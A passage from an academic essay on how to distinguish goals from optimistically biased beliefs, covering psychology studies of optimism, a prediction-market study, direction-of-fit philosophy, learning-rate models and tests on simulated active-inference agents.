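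The agent has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent settles on its policy, which it can adapt to, from those made afterwards, which it can't. Cutting the wire in secret is the later kind. Their proof that the method correctly identifies decisions and objectives also relies on the strong assumptions that agents choose optimally in every situation the experimenter creates and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The proof leaves out objectives that no decision affects, so a wish for dry weather is as hard to detect with this method as it is from forecasts.

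A thermostat on its own fails the test because it would keep switching in the same way if the heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They take a similar view of most policies learned by reinforcement learning, because the finished policy no longer changes but retraining in an altered environment would produce a different one. Whether a trained network passes may therefore depend on whether the investigator retrains it. A network that could detect such a change from its inputs and respond without retraining would pass on its own.

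### Perceived control and optimism in people

People are more optimistic about events they think they can control. In a 1980 study by the psychologist Neil Weinstein, 258 college students compared their own chances of 42 life events with their classmates' chances. On the whole, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad events less likely, and perceived control was among the factors that predicted the size of the difference. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems* (1982), Weinstein asked 100 students about 45 hazards. They rated their own risk as below average for 34 of them, and perceived control again tended to increase this optimism.

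*Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (Klein and Helweg-Larsen, 2002) combined 27 independent samples and found the same relationship, although its strength varied with nationality, whether participants were students and how researchers measured optimism. An earlier version of the analysis, covering 21 studies, gave a correlation of 0.49, which *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?* (Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, 2001) describes as a large effect.

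Some studies compare events that differ in how controllable they are, such as a car accident caused by a burst tyre and one on a sharp bend. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd point out that such events may also differ in how serious or common they are, and they prefer studies that measure each person's sense of control. In the three they could analyse, people who felt less control gave higher estimates of their own risk and, less consistently, of other people's risk.

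*Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* covers a much larger sample, more than 8,600 people during the pandemic. They thought they had a fair amount of control over catching COVID-19 and little over how ill it would make them. They were also more optimistic for themselves than for others, and this difference was larger for infection (an effect of 0.80 standard deviations) than for severity (0.35). Differences in perceived control accounted for part of this gap, though apparently a small part.

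These results seem to fit what the controllability test predicts for people with goals, but they show how people rate themselves against others, not whether their forecasts are accurate. Someone can think herself safer than average and still overestimate her risk. Helweg-Larsen, in *Overview of Moderators*, describes a survey of 813 people with poorly controlled high blood pressure. They thought they were less likely than similar people to have a heart attack, but they estimated their own risk as higher than the risk calculated for them. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd note that in studies with objective data, the bias seems to come more from overestimating other people's risk than from underestimating one's own.

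A more serious objection is that perceived control can make accurate people look optimistic. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, give the example of lung cancer. The average risk includes smokers, so a non-smoker who rates her own risk as below average is using what she knows about her behaviour. The lamp owner's self-prediction works the same way. If asked to compare its lamp with the average person's, the goal-only agent would correctly say that its own is more likely to be on.

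Such accurate answers should average to zero across a whole population, but the usual rating scale prevents this. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. Harris and colleagues imagine that everyone knows whether they will get it. The 6% who will get it circle +3, the top of the scale, and the other 94% circle −1, meaning slightly less likely than average. The mean is −0.76, which researchers would interpret as optimism even though everyone is right. Rare good events should produce apparent pessimism for the same reason, because most people will correctly expect to miss out on them.

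Harris and colleagues found this pattern among 102 students who rated 40 events. The students thought that rare good things, such as a very high starting salary, were less likely to happen to them than to others. The perceived frequency of an event explained 58.4% of the variation in their comparative ratings. Perceived control explained another 6%, and how much they wanted the event explained nothing further.

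In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave all the students the same information. The students looked at a grid of hospital beds, some of them contaminated, and estimated the chance that they, or a student called Sarah, would be put in a contaminated one. Their estimates were no lower for themselves than for Sarah. This tests bias more cleanly than a questionnaire about real life, but nobody in the story could choose a bed, so it doesn't show whether optimism would have appeared if they could.

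*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013), a review, argues that earlier criticisms of this kind apply mainly to comparisons made by groups and are less damaging than they seem even there. Optimism measured in other ways could therefore still be real. Still, the correlation with perceived control can't show that people's goals influence their forecasts, because accurate self-prediction would produce it too. A better study would hold the behaviour fixed, for instance by asking smokers to estimate the risk of lung cancer for themselves and for a stranger who smokes just as much.

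### Markets in other people's goals

*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) compares forecasts about people's own goals with what happened. The data come from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that other users pose. The price of a bet serves as a probability. Some users ask about themselves, for example "Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?", and others trade on the answer.

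The researchers examined 6,150 of these markets, created by 1,660 people. The final prices implied that the answer would be yes 49.4% of the time, but it was yes only 45.0% of the time, an overestimate of 4.4 percentage points. The overestimate was 0.9 points for 6,272 markets about outside events, created by people who had never asked about themselves. The difference between personal questions and outside events shrank to 2.2 points when the researchers compared markets with similar prices, trading activity and timescales, and to 1.9 points when they also compared markets created by the same person. Much of the error came from markets with final prices between 20% and 80%, where prices were 9.4 points too high for personal questions and 1.2 points too high for outside events.

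Most of the traders had no control over the outcomes, yet their prices resembled the pattern that supposedly marks a goal, with a clear skew for outcomes that someone controls and very little for other events. The overpricing appeared within a day of a market's opening, even where the person who asked the question never traded. During that first day, traders moved prices for outside events down by 4.5 points on average, towards the rate at which such events happen, but moved prices for personal questions down by only 0.8 points, excluding questions about outcomes the person wouldn't want.

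So a skew can occur mostly in forecasts of controllable outcomes and still be a mistake, made by forecasters who can't influence those outcomes. The traders may have overestimated how often people do what they plan to do. That would be an error about P(a | z), like that of the agent who expects to use the switch more reliably than it does. Fixing the action wouldn't help to diagnose this error. If the question is whether someone will go to the gym, the action is also the outcome, so fixing it leaves nothing to forecast.

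Chen and colleagues consider two explanations, that traders share the person's hopes or that they treat a stated plan as evidence because they know little else about the person. The 294 markets about unwanted outcomes, such as falling ill or breaking a streak, were not noticeably overpriced, with a gap of 0.5 points, which fits shared hopes. But traders who relied on how rarely such things happen would also have lowered those prices, and traders who had interacted with the person before did no better or worse than strangers.

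Goals that depended on effort, such as exercising or writing, were overpriced by 6.3 points, compared with 3.3 points for outcomes that other people or chance helped to decide. This comparison is the closest in the study to the controllability test, but also among the weakest. Two people who coded the questions agreed only 65% of the time on how much an outcome depended on the person. Among markets with similar prices, the difference was 2.4 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

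The prices may also have affected the outcomes, since the people who asked the questions could see them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people may put less effort into a goal once others have acknowledged it, because the acknowledgement already feels like progress. If a high price had that effect, it would make the predicted outcome less likely. It is still an open question whether high prices encourage people or make them complacent.

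Prices also weren't closer to the truth for people with a longer record of past goals. Among markets with intermediate prices, the overestimate was 6.6 points for people with no previously settled personal markets and 13.7 points for people with thirty or more. Chen and colleagues caution that later markets involve different traders and different goals, so this doesn't show that the same forecasters failed to learn from evidence.

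## Do goals resist evidence, and do biased beliefs give way to it?

A woman who believes there is milk in the fridge stops believing it when she opens the door and sees none. If she only wants there to be milk, she still wants it and may go out to buy some. The update-resistance test applies this distinction to skewed forecasts.

### Michael Smith's account

In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between goals and beliefs with a man who shops from a list and a detective who writes down everything the man buys. The list and the record may contain exactly the same words, but if the man's purchases don't match his list, he has made the mistake, whereas if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

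Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, described this contrast in terms of dispositions. When a person perceives that not-p, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the person to bring p about.

Smith was defending Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. He argued that no single state could be both a belief and a desire about the same thing, because such a state would have to both disappear and persist on the same occasion. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, replies that a state can give way to evidence about one thing while motivating a person to do another. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would drop the belief if she found a decisive reason against it, but while she holds it, it disposes her to be faithful. If Bromwich is right,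 a state that yields to evidence may still drive behaviour without a desire.

The agent that Junker and colleagues place in an entirely blue world fits Smith's account well. Suppose it starts as if it had seen red and blue once each, so it expects red half the time, and its preference prior gives red a probability of 0.88. After it has seen blue 98 more times and red not at all, it expects red only one time in a hundred, but its preference prior still gives red a probability of 0.88.

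While everything is blue, the preference doesn't affect what the agent does, because every policy has the same risk of about 2.05. If a door then opens onto a room where the agent thinks it has an even chance of seeing red, the risk of going there is only 0.43. Ignoring anything it might learn on the way, the agent goes there with a probability of about 0.83. Someone who had watched it only in the blue period could easily have concluded that the evidence had gradually removed its preference.

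### Stubborn beliefs and fickle desires

People don't always behave as Smith's account predicts. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) describes Fred, who sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it won't rain. Jim won't let any appearance shake his conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but stops supporting them whenever they start to lose. Taken literally, Smith's account implies that Fred and Jim merely have wishes and that Sue merely believed her team would win.

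One possible reply draws on Smith's suggestion that betting can reveal a desire. If Sue wants the 49ers to win, she should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery whose prize is a 49ers victory. Sobel and Copp answer that she wants the team to beat its opponents in a real contest, which nobody can award as a prize.

Another reply relies on Smith's phrase "tends to". Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, compares this tendency to the solubility of sugar. Sugar is still soluble even when it sits undissolved in saturated water, and likewise a belief might tend to lapse even when something else keeps it in place. Law doesn't think the reply works, because some beliefs seem to lack the tendency altogether. He imagines drawing two lines on a board, confirming by measurement that they are equal, and then adding the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines now look unequal,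 but he has no inclination to stop believing that they are equal.

The solubility reply would also make the test hard to use. If an investigator can always blame a failure to update on interference, no amount of resistance is evidence that a state isn't a belief. The investigator would need to identify the interference separately, as a chemist can by measuring how much sugar is already in the water.

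Sobel and Copp object more generally that a perception dislodges a belief only if the person accepts it as evidence. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to think the road is wet, because she knows the appearance is misleading. Accepting something as evidence is itself a belief, so the definition of belief would be circular. Allowing any state with the content that not-p to dislodge the belief doesn't help, because such states can also dislodge desires. For example, settled contentment at never having seen Paris can remove the desire to see it.

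This circularity is a serious problem for a definition of belief, but less so for an experimenter, who can take some beliefs for granted while investigating others. It does suggest that when an agent's skew survives contrary evidence, the experimenter should check, as a control, that the agent took the evidence in. One way is to see whether the same observations changed its forecasts of related outcomes that are neither good nor bad for it. If those forecasts didn't change, the agent may simply distrust the source.

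In response to these difficulties, some philosophers define belief and desire by what ought to happen to them. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that beliefs are states that the world can give us reason to change, whereas desires give us reason to change the world. Fred's conviction is then a belief because the clouds give him reason to abandon it, whether or not he does. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) also favours a normative reading, though it warns that Kant's followers could accept one as readily as Hume's. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, uses Gregory's definition in a theory of what makes things valuable.

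Sobel and Copp think this gets the explanation backwards. In their view, Fred ought to respond to the clouds because his state is a belief, so some other fact must make it a belief. Law adds that both sets of norms can apply to a single state. If someone offers you a huge sum to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it, you have evidence against the belief and a financial reason to keep it.

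The normative reading correctly classifies Fred's state as a belief, but an investigator can observe only whether a state changes, not whether it ought to. By that measure, Fred's belief looks like a goal. The other half of Smith's account is more useful here, because a desire also disposes its owner to bring about what it represents, and Fred does nothing to keep the rain away. Resistance to evidence is therefore a stronger sign of a goal when the state also leads the agent to try to make its content true, although a false belief can produce similar behaviour, as in the case of the optimistic gambler.

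### Resistance in degrees

When an agent follows Bayes' rule exactly, how far evidence moves its belief depends on its prior counts, the successes and failures it behaves as if it had already seen. An agent with prior counts of 90 successes and 10 failures starts with an estimate of 0.90 for the chance of success. Suppose the true chance is 0.50 and the agent makes 100 observations, half of them successes. Its counts become 140 and 60, and its estimate falls to 0.70. An agent with prior counts of 900 and 100 also starts at 0.90, but the same evidence changes its counts to 950 and 150, and its estimate falls only to 0.86.

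More generally, let m be the starting estimate, K the total of the prior counts, n the number of observations and q the proportion of them that are favourable. The new estimate is

(Km + nq) / (K + n)

and the distance between this estimate and q is (m − q) multiplied by K/(K + n). After as many observations as there were prior counts, half of the original error remains. For the agents above, that takes 100 observations and 1,000 observations respectively. After 10,000 observations, again half favourable, their estimates are about 0.50 and 0.54.

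An investigator therefore learns little from a single update. One unfavourable observation lowers the estimates to 0.891 and 0.899, and either change could be mistaken for no change. The test must also consider where the estimates settle in the long run, which can require a great deal of evidence. To get within 0.01 of the truth, the less confident agent needs 3,900 observations and the more confident one needs 39,000. An agent with infinitely large prior counts would never change its estimate, however wrong it was.

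An investigator can save some of this effort by using early updates to predict later ones. If an estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.86 after 100 balanced observations, about 91% of the error remains, which implies prior counts of about 1,000. A belief of this kind should fall to about 0.54 after 10,000 observations. If it is still at 0.86, the agent is not updating on the evidence in this way, and the investigator needs another explanation.

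### A belief that never gives way

One other explanation is that the agent learns more from good news than from bad. Suppose it keeps an estimate V of the chance of a good outcome. When the good outcome occurs, it moves V a fraction α₊ of the way towards 1. When the outcome fails to occur, it moves V a fraction α₋ of the way towards 0:

good news: V → V + α₊(1 − V)

bad news: V → V − α₋V

If the true chance is p, the average change in V is pα₊(1 − V) − (1 − p)α₋V. The estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward parts cancel out. Setting the average change to zero and solving for V gives

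V* = pα₊ / (pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋)

With p = 0.5, α₊ = 0.4 and α₋ = 0.1, the result is 0.20/0.25, or 0.8. At 0.8, good news raises the estimate by 0.08 and bad news, which is equally frequent, lowers it by 0.08. More observations don't correct the estimate, which keeps fluctuating around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Cutting both learning rates to a tenth reduces the standard deviation to about 0.04 but leaves the average at 0.8.

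The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds:

V* / (1 − V*) = (α₊ / α₋) × p / (1 − p)

The agent ends up multiplying the true odds by the ratio of its learning rates, which here is 4. The biased lamp agent multiplied the odds of every good outcome by the same number, so unequal learning could have produced its bias. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the agent's average estimate is accurate.

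This skew persists however much evidence arrives, but V still estimates a probability and changes when that probability does. If the true chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the estimate falls from 0.8 to about 0.31. If the good outcome stops occurring, each observation cuts the estimate by 10%, taking it from 0.8 to below 0.01 after 42 failures. An investigator can therefore learn more by withholding the good outcome completely than by mixing good and bad outcomes.

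| State, starting at 0.90 | After 100 observations, half favourable | After 10,000 observations, half favourable | After 10,000 observations, none favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief with prior counts of 90 and 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Belief with prior counts of 900 and 100 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Belief with learning rates of 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.80 on average | 0.80 on average | 0.00 |
| Fixed preference prior | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

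Withholding the outcome wouldn't expose an agent that ignored bad news entirely. If α₋, the learning rate for bad news, is zero, failures never lower the agent's estimate, so it would behave as if it had a fixed preference for as long as the failures lasted.

### How people respond to good and bad news

Psychologists usually look for unequal learning in people with a task that Tali Sharot and colleagues introduced in 2011. A participant estimates her chance of suffering a misfortune such as card fraud, sees a statistic for how often it happens, and then estimates her own chance again. The researchers count the statistic as good news if it is lower than her first estimate and as bad news if it is higher. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, which adapts the task to 20 possible consequences of global warming, divides the size of each change by the error in the first estimate.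 Someone who moves from 40% to 28% after seeing a figure of 25% has corrected 12 points of a 15-point error, for a score of 0.8. Someone who moves from 10% to 13% after seeing the same figure has corrected only 3 of 15 points, for a score of 0.2. The score is a rough learning rate for a single observation.

In the original study and many later ones, people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that unbiased people can also produce this pattern. One difficulty is that the statistic describes the average person, while the participant is estimating her own risk. Suppose she thinks that 30% of people suffer card fraud but puts her own risk at 20% because she is careful. She then learns that the true average is 25%. The researchers record this as bad news because 25% is higher than her estimate of 20%. But she has learned that fraud is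 rarer than she thought, and if she still considers herself as careful as before, Bayes' rule lowers her own estimate to about 16%. The researchers would conclude that she had moved the wrong way after bad news.

Equally large corrections to the average risk also don't call for equally large changes in a person's estimate of her own risk. Suppose a careless person thinks the average risk is 30% and her own odds are twice the average, which puts her own risk at 46%. Learning that the average is 20% should lower her estimate by 13 points, while learning that it is 40% should raise it by only 11. For someone whose odds are half the average, the imbalance goes the other way. An unbiased group could therefore look optimistic or pessimistic, depending on the events and on who takes part.

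Garrett and Sharot (2017) responded in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that the critique's methods were flawed. In three tests, they found optimistic updating for both pleasant and unpleasant events, and people's responses to good news were closer to Bayes' rule than their responses to bad news. They had already conceded part of the point in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), which found that people also updated unevenly when estimating risks for the population as a whole, but that their prior beliefs could account for it. When people estimated their own risks, the asymmetry remained under different definitions of good news.

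*Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* used a Bayesian model from Shah and colleagues to simulate how a dispassionate person would respond to the same information. The simulated people updated more after bad news, while the real participants updated more after good news. The difference in the real participants persisted after the researchers controlled for participants' first estimates, their beliefs about base rates and the size of their errors. In 2022, Burton and colleagues reported that people update unevenly even about neutral events, where they have nothing to be optimistic about. This would suggest a fault in the task, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* failed to replicate the result.

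The asymmetry in beliefs about one's own future seems real, though the method makes its size hard to judge. Each trial records a single response to a single statistic, so the task can't show whether the skew would last. The asymmetry also doesn't mean that the participants' estimates are goals. In the climate study, people who updated more optimistically later did less for the environment. We would expect this if they believed things would turn out well, but not if their estimates were driving them to make that happen.

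Stankevicius, Huys and colleagues (2014), in *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, instead gave 51 participants repeated evidence by showing them abstract patterns, each followed by a full or an empty treasure chest. Every pattern had its own fixed chance of reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and appeared about four times. Participants then chose between the pattern and a coloured square with a stated chance of reward. The researchers used these choices to estimate the prior counts each person seemed to bring to a new pattern.

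People who scored as optimists on a standard questionnaire had an average prior of 0.47, compared with 0.33 for pessimists. The true average was 0.5, so the optimists were not overoptimistic about the patterns. The researchers also fitted models with separate learning rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. In these models, optimism scores correlated with the starting estimate but with neither learning rate. The models also explained the choices less well for their complexity than a model using prior counts did.

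A prior of this kind should matter less as evidence accumulates. If both groups' priors had the weight of two observations, the difference of 0.14 between them would shrink to about 0.05 after four presentations and 0.02 after ten. In a second experiment, with new participants and about ten presentations of each pattern, the correlation between optimism scores and priors fell from 0.44 to 0.01. The researchers also showed each pattern in a block this time instead of mixing it with others, which may have made the rewards easier to remember. However, they found a similar effect within the first experiment, where optimists and pessimists differed significantly only on patterns they had seen fewer than four times.

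These results don't contradict those from Sharot's task, because few people care much about an abstract pattern. The same person may revise one optimistic belief after a few observations but keep another, about her own health, after just as many.

An optimistic belief can resist bad news in the short run and still give way later. In *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025) build an agent that has a belief, stored separately from its preferences, about whether it lives in favourable conditions. While the agent believes that it does, it learns more from good outcomes than from bad ones. But it also learns about the conditions by counting, so a simulated childhood with enough bad and stressful events can remove the optimism. Over a few observations, the effect of this belief would look like unequal learning that never corrects itself, and only a longer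 run would show the difference.

### Goals that change with evidence

Many goals respond to evidence because the agent pursues them as a means to something else. A thirsty woman who wants a glass of tap water stops wanting it when she learns that the water is contaminated, although she is still thirsty. *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* (Cox, 2020) examines the view that an instrumental desire consists at least partly of the beliefs and further desires that explain it. On that view, when the woman stops believing that the water will safely relieve her thirst, she loses part of the desire itself.

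Her desire vanished when she heard the news, but the news was not evidence that she wouldn't get any water. If the tap had run dry, she would have gone on wanting water from it. An investigator who saw the desire vanish might mistake it for a belief. The update-resistance test works for instrumental goals as long as the experimenter withholds the outcome without changing what it leads to.

For example, suppose an agent in a maze game collects keys because they open the exit. If the experimenter removes the keys from most levels, the agent should still head for any key it sees. If the experimenter replaces the lock with a push button, an agent that wanted keys only for the exit should lose interest in them once it has learned about the button. An agent that had come to want keys for their own sake would keep collecting them. Changing the lock therefore helps to distinguish these two kinds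 of goal, but is a poor way to distinguish a goal from a belief.

Some desires fade because their owner can't satisfy them. Law cites the economist Amartya Sen's finding that Indian women rated their health as better than men rated theirs, even though the women were no healthier. Sen's explanation was that the women knew health care was less available to them, and Law concludes that their desire for good care had adapted to what they could expect. The ratings may reflect something else, such as a lower standard for good health, so they are indirect evidence that the women's desires changed. But if desires adapt in this way, they fail the test just as Sue's support for the 49ers does.

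Making the outcome available again would help an investigator interpret such cases. The red-seeking agent goes through the door as soon as it has a chance of seeing red, because its preference never faded. An agent whose preference had faded would show no special interest in the room.

### Predictions that drive movement

The update-resistance test is hardest to apply to the optimistic-prior design, where precision alone determines whether a prediction behaves as a goal or as a belief. Suppose that a brain predicts an arm angle of 90 degrees while the arm hangs at 0. In the simplest model, the brain's estimate is the average of the prediction and the sensation, weighted by their precision. If the prediction is nine times as precise as the sensation, the estimate is 81 degrees and the arm goes up. If the precisions are reversed, the estimate is 9 degrees, and the brain has more or less accepted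 that the arm is down.

Enough evidence can overturn even the more precise prediction. Suppose someone straps the arm down and the brain treats each sensation as new evidence. The prediction starts with the weight of nine sensations, so after 81 readings of 0 degrees the estimate falls to 9 degrees. The brain would then have little reason to lift the arm once the strap came off, whereas a person who had wanted to raise her arm all along would presumably do it at once. To behave like a lasting desire, the prediction has to be so precise that no amount of error can revise it, or something has to keep restoring its precision.

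Junker and colleagues doubt that the theory can easily explain where that precision comes from. If the agent adjusts it as it sees fit, the explanation tacitly reintroduces desire, because it relies on a second agent inside the first that wants some predictions to prevail. If precision follows Bayes' rule, as the theory's own principles seem to require, then evidence should be able to reduce it.

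Predictions that resist evidence are also an answer to the dark room problem. An agent that wanted only to avoid surprises could sit in a dark room, correctly predicting darkness. If it also predicted a full stomach, and that prediction resisted evidence of hunger, it would eventually leave to find food. But in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Colin Klein argues that the proposed solutions to the problem are either empirically inadequate or too demanding to compute.

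Klein (2021), in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, adds the dilemma that a prediction must be fixed to explain action but revisable to explain learning. Junker and colleagues illustrate this with contaminated water. Suppose a woman drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction must hold firm through long periods of thirst, or she could remove the error by concluding that she is someone who goes thirsty. But when she learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction must change, or she will drink it anyway.

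A defender of the design could write an exception into the prediction, such as "unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction would then persist through a drought but stop applying once the woman learned of contamination, just as an instrumental desire would, and an investigator who only withheld water would classify it as a goal. But she would also need exceptions for water that belongs to someone else, water that is too hot to drink, and an almost endless list of other cases, with similar lists for everything else she does. Junker and colleagues find it implausible that anyone's beliefs are that complex. In the separate-preference design, she can keep her beliefs about thirst and water and lower her preference for the tap.

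## How do the tests fare on simulated agents whose goals and beliefs are known?

The builder of a simulated agent knows what each variable does, so both tests can be checked against a known answer. A variable is a goal if the agent uses it to rank policies by how good their outcomes are, and a belief if the agent uses it to predict those outcomes. Nobody seems to have run either test on the agents described below, but their equations and published simulations are enough to work out most of the results.

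### Preferences kept apart from forecasts

In the separate-preference design, preferences affect only the expected free energy of each policy. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022) gives the most general form of this design. The builder writes one model of the states and observations that follow from each course of action, P(s, o | a), and another of those the agent prefers, P(s, o).

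In *Active Inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues tested such an agent on a frozen lake, a three-by-three grid with a Frisbee in one of two squares and a hole in the other. The preference array, C, gave the Frisbee a value of 4 and the hole −4 in natural logarithms, which makes the Frisbee e⁸, or about 2,981, times as probable as the hole. The agent began with even odds on which square held the Frisbee, so its forecast of finding it on a route to either square would have been 0.5. An investigator who mistook C for a forecast would think the agent far too confident.

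The researchers also ran a "null" agent with the same model of the lake but no preferences. Over 500 episodes on a lake that never changed, the agent with preferences reached the Frisbee 99.9% of the time and the null agent 50% of the time. Accurate forecasts of their own success would therefore have differed by about 50 percentage points. But if an experimenter had shown both agents the same evidence and chosen their route for them, their forecasts would have matched, because that calculation doesn't use C. The controllability test therefore correctly classifies the preference as a goal.

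In other runs, the researchers swapped the Frisbee and the hole five times. After each swap, the agent failed for one episode, changed its belief about where the Frisbee was, and went to the other square. C stayed the same throughout. The preference therefore passes the update-resistance test too, but this is hardly surprising, since the agent had no way of changing C.

On the lake, a preference can also look like pessimism. When the researchers removed the agent's liking for the Frisbee but kept its dislike of the hole, it avoided both squares until its 15 moves ran out. It had nothing to gain from the Frisbee, so it had no reason to risk visiting either square as long as either might contain the hole. Its model allowed for only one hole, but an observer might conclude that it expected one in each square.

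### What preferences do to learned beliefs

Preferences can still influence an agent's forecasts indirectly, by determining what it experiences. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents for each of four kinds of preference. Each agent had 200 episodes of five steps to learn where its moves led on a three-by-three grid. Six of the 256 possible policies ended in the goal corner.

Agents with hard goals and a chain of intermediate goals succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards, and they settled on one of the six routes. Agents with only the final goal were less reliable, but they discovered all six routes. At least 60% of them succeeded in most episodes, apart from a sharp drop around episode 50.

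Suppose an investigator asks a trained agent of each kind what would happen if it took a route that the agents with intermediate goals never use. Their forecasts may well differ because their preferences differ, even though the action is fixed. The preference would then look like a biased belief. The investigator can avoid this mistake by changing C in an agent that has finished learning, instead of comparing agents that learned under different preferences. This doesn't alter the agent's model of the grid, so its forecasts for each route stay the same.

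Torresan and colleagues also found that agents without intermediate goals sometimes rated failing policies above successful ones. This results from how the agents calculate risk, although it looks like unfounded optimism about unfamiliar routes. Suppose a hard goal gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. The risk is 0.08 if the agent is certain it will be on the goal square, and 4.61 if it is certain it will be on one particular wrong square. If it spreads its forecast evenly over all nine squares, the risk is 1.91, because a vague forecast overlaps with the preference more than a confident forecast of the wrong square does.

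The same goal applies at every step, so a familiar four-move route that spends three steps on other squares before reaching the goal has a total risk of 13.9, compared with 7.6 for a completely unfamiliar route. On risk alone, the agent favours the unfamiliar route even though it gives itself only a one in nine chance of ending at the goal. An observer who inferred the agent's beliefs from its choices would think it was optimistic, but one who read its forecast would see that it was uncertain.

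### Preferences that tilt beliefs about the future

Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, put the preference prior into the generative model and treat future observations as hidden states. The prior is flat for the past, so it doesn't affect the agent's beliefs about what has already happened. For the future, the agent's belief about where a policy leads minimises the sum of risk, ambiguity and complexity. Risk and ambiguity also appear in expected free energy. Complexity measures how far the belief departs from what the agent's transition model predicts. Risk pulls the belief towards the preference and complexity pulls it towards the prediction, so it ends up somewhere in between.

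A two-outcome case shows how large the distortion can be. The derivation is not Parr and Friston's own, but it follows from their update equation. Suppose that each state produces exactly one observation and each observation comes from exactly one state, so that outcomes and states are the same thing and the ambiguity is zero. At the final step of a plan there is no later state to take into account. Let p(s) be the prediction from the agent's transition model, C(s) the preference and Q(s) the resulting belief. The update equation reduces to

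ln Q(s) = ln p(s) + ln C(s) − ln Q(s) + constant

Adding ln Q(s) to both sides and halving gives

Q(s) ∝ √(p(s) × C(s))

With a neutral prediction of 0.5 for each outcome and preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, the square roots of prediction times preference are √0.45, or 0.67, and √0.05, or 0.22. The first is three times the second, so the agent believes the preferred outcome has a probability of 0.75.

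The same formula applies to the lamp with the faulty switch and to tomorrow's weather, if the agent has a preference of 0.9 each for light and for dry weather.

| Outcome | Accurate forecast | Belief of the generalised free energy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, experimenter sets the switch to on | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Lamp on, experimenter sets the switch to off | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Lamp on, wire disconnected | 0.50 | 0.75 |
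| Dry weather | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The skew remains when the experimenter sets the switch, and it affects outcomes that the agent can't influence. The preference therefore fails the controllability test and counts as a biased belief. That label is partly right, because the agent's forecasts are wrong. But the agent also uses the preference to rank its policies, so it has a goal too.

Unlike ordinary optimism, this distortion can lower the forecast of a good outcome. The biased agent that multiplied the odds of every good outcome by 4 forecast 0.99 for a lamp whose switch was on. Here the forecast falls slightly, from 0.95 to 0.93, because the preference pulls forecasts towards 0.9, whether they start above or below it.

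Engineers still put preferences into the generative model. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) adds preferred observations to the model for several future steps and obtains actions by ordinary inference. The distortion would be larger if an agent multiplied its prediction by its preference, as in Bayes' rule. With a preference of 0.9, a neutral prediction of 0.5 would also become 0.9.

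Parr and Friston compared their generalised agent with a standard one in a maze where a cue reveals which of two arms probably holds a reward. Both agents visited the cue and then collected the reward. But at first the standard agent expected to stay at the cue, while the generalised agent expected to end up in one of the arms. The generalised agent's optimistic forecast was closer to what happened, so an investigator who judged the agents by their forecasts would have rated it more accurate despite its distorted beliefs. This is another reason to fix the policy before asking an agent what it expects.

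In Parr and Friston's comparison, the standard agent reached the reward without optimistically distorted beliefs. It needed a preference for the reward and an accurate idea of how to get it. This suggests that action doesn't depend on such distortions, although Parr and Friston argue that it may, because nobody would shop for ingredients without believing they would end up eating dinner.

The update-resistance test correctly classifies the preference as a goal. If the disconnected lamp is on half the time, the agent's prediction settles at 0.5, but its belief stays at 0.75 however long it watches. Withholding light altogether could mislead an investigator who sees only the agent's beliefs. Once the agent's prediction has fallen to one in 10,000, its belief falls to 0.03, much as it would if the agent learned unevenly from good and bad news. The preference, C, still gives light a probability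 of 0.9, so the agent would turn the lamp on if someone reconnected the wire and the agent learned that the switch worked again.

### Optimism added to fixed preferences

Fisher and colleagues' model represents optimism separately from preferences. An agent's level of optimism is the probability it assigns to being in an optimistic state rather than a pessimistic one.

Fisher and colleagues distinguish the optimism in this model from a generic optimism bias that all active-inference agents have. The model's optimism is a belief that good outcomes are more likely, and it belongs to the array that relates states to observations. The generic bias is part of policy selection, in which agents believe that the policy with the lowest expected free energy will best achieve their preferences. That belief implies nothing about whether the odds are good.

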